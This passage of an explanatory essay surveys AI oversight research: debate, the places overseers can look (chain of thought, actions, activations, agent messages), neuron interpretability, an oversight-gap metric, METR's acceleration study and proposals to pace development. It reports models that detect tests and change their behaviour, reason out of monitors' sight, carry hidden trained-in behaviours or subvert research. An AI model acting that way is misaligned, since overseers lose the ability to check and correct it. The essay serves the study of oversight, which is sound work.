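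The method can also reject honest arguments. If a conclusion needs 100 independent claims to all be true, and each is 99 per cent likely to be true, the conclusion has only a 37 per cent chance of holding. An estimator could therefore discredit a sound argument by doubting every claim slightly. The paper deals with this by assuming that an honest prover can find a stable argument, one whose conclusion survives small errors in the estimates. An argument that needs any 60 of 100 independent pieces of evidence to be true would be stable, because if each is 99 per cent likely to be true, at least 60 almost certainly are.

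It is unclear how many important questions have stable arguments. Mathematical proofs usually aren't stable, because a single false step invalidates the proof, although a proof checker can verify them. The guarantee also requires an estimator with computing power comparable to the prover's and people who judge the smallest claims correctly. Within those limits, the result is encouraging because a dishonest debater can no longer force an opponent to do vastly more work just by making an argument longer.

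### Where overseers can look

Debate depends on how models argue under questioning, but overseers can also watch what models do while they work. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026), a review for the UK government's AI Security Institute, examines whether this kind of oversight will last. It draws on interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, nonprofits and universities, and on a survey of the research literature. It focuses on detecting unwanted behaviour, a more modest goal than supervising the training of superhuman systems.

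UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, lists four places to look, each of which depends on features of current models that could disappear.

| Where to look | What it can reveal | What could make it less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a task | The model's plans and reasons | Models that reason without writing it down |
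| External actions | What the model did to files, websites and other systems | Tasks so complicated that harm is hard to recognise |
| Internal activations, the numbers a network computes as it runs | Concepts the model uses but does not mention | Concepts with no human equivalent |
| Messages between AI systems | How several agents coordinate | Messages in a form other than text |

According to the review, existing techniques mostly work well on today's systems. Chain of thought is currently the most informative source. Monitoring actions alone provides a minimum level of oversight, mainly for tasks where harmful actions are obvious. Developers have begun to use simple tests of internal activations in some products, but more advanced tests are not yet reliable enough to make up for the other sources if they fail.

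Taylor and colleagues identify more than twenty ways in which oversight could get worse, and conclude that it probably will unless developers act. Models increasingly detect tests and change their behaviour in response, which already makes the tests less informative. Few developers routinely track the features that oversight depends on, so oversight could weaken without their noticing.

Greater capability can undermine oversight, and chain of thought is the clearest example. Current models have to write out their reasoning on hard problems, just as most people need paper to multiply two seven-digit numbers but not to multiply seven by eight. Overseers can read that reasoning. As models improve, they become better monitors, but they can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read.

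There are signs that this has started. Seven months after the review, Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He adds that OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Two comparisons between successive models don't establish a long trend, but both come from the companies that built the models and are in the direction the review predicted.

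The experts disagreed about several things that will affect how much oversight survives:

- whether developers will adopt "latent reasoning" designs, in which models do all their reasoning internally
- how much to conclude from honeypots, which are staged situations meant to tempt a model into misbehaving
- whether a model trained to be open about its reasoning will stay that way in real use.

The review bases its estimates of how likely each problem is on judgement rather than measurement, and they cover only the period before AI fully automates AI research. Its conclusion that oversight is likely to get worse also mixes two kinds of cause. Models get better at recognising tests as their general capability improves, so this cause resembles absorption. A switch to latent reasoning would be a design choice that developers could avoid.

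### Reading neurons

Evidence about internal activations became more encouraging in late 2026. An AI model is a network of many simple units called neurons, each of which combines the numbers it receives and passes on a result, called its activation. Researchers had long thought that most neurons were unreadable because each responded to several unrelated things. The best-known example, a neuron in an image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers explained this by superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons for all its concepts uses the same neurons to represent unrelated ones.

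In October, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a misreading. He works at Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, and had helped find some of the original examples. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he treats a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that roughly 90 per cent of poles have one main job, about 7 per cent have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand 2 to 4 per cent.

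Many neurons that seem to have several unrelated functions developed them from a single one. A neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Cammarata also retrained the old image model with design improvements that engineers had introduced to make networks learn better. He had once found almost no readable neurons in its last layer, but after the retraining 99 to 100 per cent were easy to interpret. The engineers had unintentionally made networks easier to understand, so not every technical advance adds complexity for overseers.

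In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) of Anthropic looked at what neurons contribute to a model's output as well as what activates them. One neuron was active for both a question about password-cracking software and a question about the author of a Gospel. Both times it helped the model produce the name "John" (the software is John the Ripper). In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

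An overseer can understand each part of an AI model and still not understand the whole. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models to see how many neurons each one has to keep active, for every word or part of a word, to leave its predictions almost unchanged. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold because the largest model has so many more neurons. An overseer who wants to follow a whole computation therefore has more parts to follow in a larger model.

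The largest Gemma 3 model has about a hundred times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest, so the work grew more slowly than the model did. Overseers can also use AI to describe the neurons, which they need to do only once per model. Working out what thousands of neurons are doing together is harder.

Other researchers remain sceptical. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) quotes replies that MIT Technology Review collected. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch, and Cammarata himself calls it a working hypothesis. Jacob Hilton, of the Alignment Research Center, estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models' inner workings. Hilton's figure concerns how the whole model works, while Cammarata's 90 per cent concerns what single neurons respond to, so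 the two do not directly conflict.

A better test is whether reading neurons helps overseers find problems. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that it helped an auditor find hidden behaviours trained into a model. It also helped show that most of the methods they tested for making a model forget hazardous knowledge seem to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. Neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These gains are real but limited, and the experiments used openly available models smaller than the best commercial ones.

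### The oversight gap

AI companies now use AI for much of their own research, including research on how to oversee AI. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, ask whether oversight of that research is keeping up. They define the oversight gap as

oversight gap = oversight needed − oversight achieved

They also distinguish between how much oversight a company does and how much it could do, because a company may have the staff and tools to check something and decide not to.

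Automation could narrow or widen the oversight gap. AI can take over routine work and leave researchers more time for checking. AI agents also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which human employees would not accept. But automated researchers produce more code and experiments, each decision may have larger consequences, and people who no longer do the work themselves may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

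The gap is a difference and legibility is a ratio, so the gap can grow while legibility stays the same. Suppose a company should check 100 decisions a month and checks 80. If AI multiplies both numbers by ten, the company still checks 80 per cent of what it should, but the number of unchecked decisions rises from 20 to 200. An absorption rate of 1 would therefore keep the proportion constant while the number of possible accidents grew.

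Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics, including how researchers spend their time, what AI systems may do without human approval, and how often AI systems try to subvert research. Only one directly tracks the oversight gap. It is the share of a company's AI-generated work that turns out to have defects, recorded separately for each level of review.

Defect rates need to be separated by level of review because the overall rate can rise when only the mix of reviews has changed. Suppose 8 per cent of lightly reviewed work has defects, compared with 2 per cent of thoroughly reviewed work. If half the work gets each kind of review, 5 per cent has defects overall. If the lightly reviewed share rises to 80 per cent, the overall figure rises to 6.8 per cent because the company is reviewing less thoroughly, even though the AI is no more error-prone. But if defects in thoroughly reviewed work rose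 from 2 to 4 per cent, that would suggest either that the work needed more oversight or that a thorough review no longer caught as much.

Most evidence on AI oversight lacks this kind of outcome measure. It would also be the most laborious metric for a company to collect, because someone would have to trace each defect to the work that caused it and find out who reviewed that work. The metric would still miss defects that nobody discovers, so Chan and colleagues also suggest experiments in which a company directs an AI system to subvert its research in a test environment and counts how often its oversight detects the subversion.

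### How fast the models are improving

If models improve faster, overseers have less time to adapt. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study so far of how fast AI is progressing inside an AI company. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time staff at the company for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test results, computing power and the use of AI.

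METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main statistical estimate is 1.9 times, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR also guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If so, the pace without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the earlier one.

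When the pace of AI progress doubles, any fixed delay in oversight leaves evaluators twice as far behind. If they take three months to test a model, their report is as far behind the newest models as a six-month evaluation used to be. The full title of the post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure", so evaluators may also need more time than before.

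The assessment shows the limits of what outsiders can check. METR could share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that it is unclear how well results from tasks with clear answers apply to messier work.

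Access to more than the public version of Anthropic's risk report let METR disagree with the company on specific points. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepts Anthropic's conclusion that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone who could read only the public version would have found it hard to judge whether they had.

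### Slowing what overseers have to oversee

Most attempts to improve oversight try to make the overseer more capable. Another approach is to limit how quickly the systems it oversees change. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive and one of the inventors of the debate method of oversight, argued for slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing risks has time to keep up.

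Two months later, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined possible legislation. It would require companies to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. It would also limit how fast AI can improve itself, for example by making a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

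A fixed wait matters more as development gets faster. If a company takes six months to build each model and must wait 90 days before starting the next, the wait stretches the cycle from six months to about nine. If AI cut the building time to one month, the same wait would stretch the cycle from one month to about four. However fast building became, the company could complete at most about four cycles a year. The real delay would be shorter, because engineers could keep working on the next model with help from an older one.

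Engels and colleagues give a formula that helps explain why the number of cycles might matter. If each new generation carries a chance p of a permanent loss of control, the chance of still being in control after n generations is

(1 − p)^n

With an invented risk of 5 per cent per generation, the chance of getting through every generation without a failure falls below half after 14 generations. That would take three and a half years at four generations a year, but more than ten years at one generation every nine months. This comparison assumes that the risk per generation stays the same, but slower development could raise it if the jumps between models become larger, or lower it if overseers use the wait well. Overseers would benefit most from the wait if they could use the stronger model for their own checks while other work on the next model still relied on the old one.

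A rule of this kind needs a definition of "much stronger". A company could divide one large improvement into several small ones, each below the limit. Regulators could instead measure the total improvement since the last waiting period, but that depends on tests that evaluators already find hard to design.

Critics also object to who is making the proposal. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and questions whether the industry should police itself. Scientific American reports a similar reaction to an earlier call by Anthropic for a pause, which sceptics saw as a business strategy because the company had just filed to sell shares. Amodei's November essay partly answers Karpf by asking for laws that would bind every company. A leading company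 still has an interest in how those laws are written, so legislators would need technical advice from people who do not work for one.

Amodei opposes stopping altogether. He thinks that a pause is not feasible, that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and that careful developers can build it safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts the last, optimistic claim without arguing for it. That claim matters a good deal to the proposal because a 90-day wait is useful only if overseers can find and fix the important problems in about that time.

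Embedded evaluators do not slow anything down by themselves, but they reduce the advantage insiders have over everyone else. They are limited mainly by how few they are and how independent they can be. METR had two and a half people at Anthropic for eleven weeks, about half a year of one person's work, at a time when AI writes most of the company's code. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of its models. It also had the right to tell readers when a redaction affected its findings, so readers at least know where they are relying on trust.

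Developers could also preserve what overseers can already read. The abstract of *Loss of Oversight* recommends that they track and report changes in the features oversight relies on, design systems to keep those features, and invest in other techniques in case those features fail. In practice, this would mean building models that continue to reason, store memories and exchange messages in ordinary text. Unlike waiting, this limits intricacy without directly limiting a model's capability.

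The main objection is that a developer that sticks to readable text will lose customers to competitors if models that reason internally turn out to be faster or cheaper, even though everyone shares the benefit of its restraint. A common rule would remove that disadvantage among the companies it covered. It would be harder to enforce than a rule about waiting, because a model can produce readable text that leaves out the reasoning that mattered. Inspectors would have to compare the text with the model's internal activations, and the tools for doing that are still immature.
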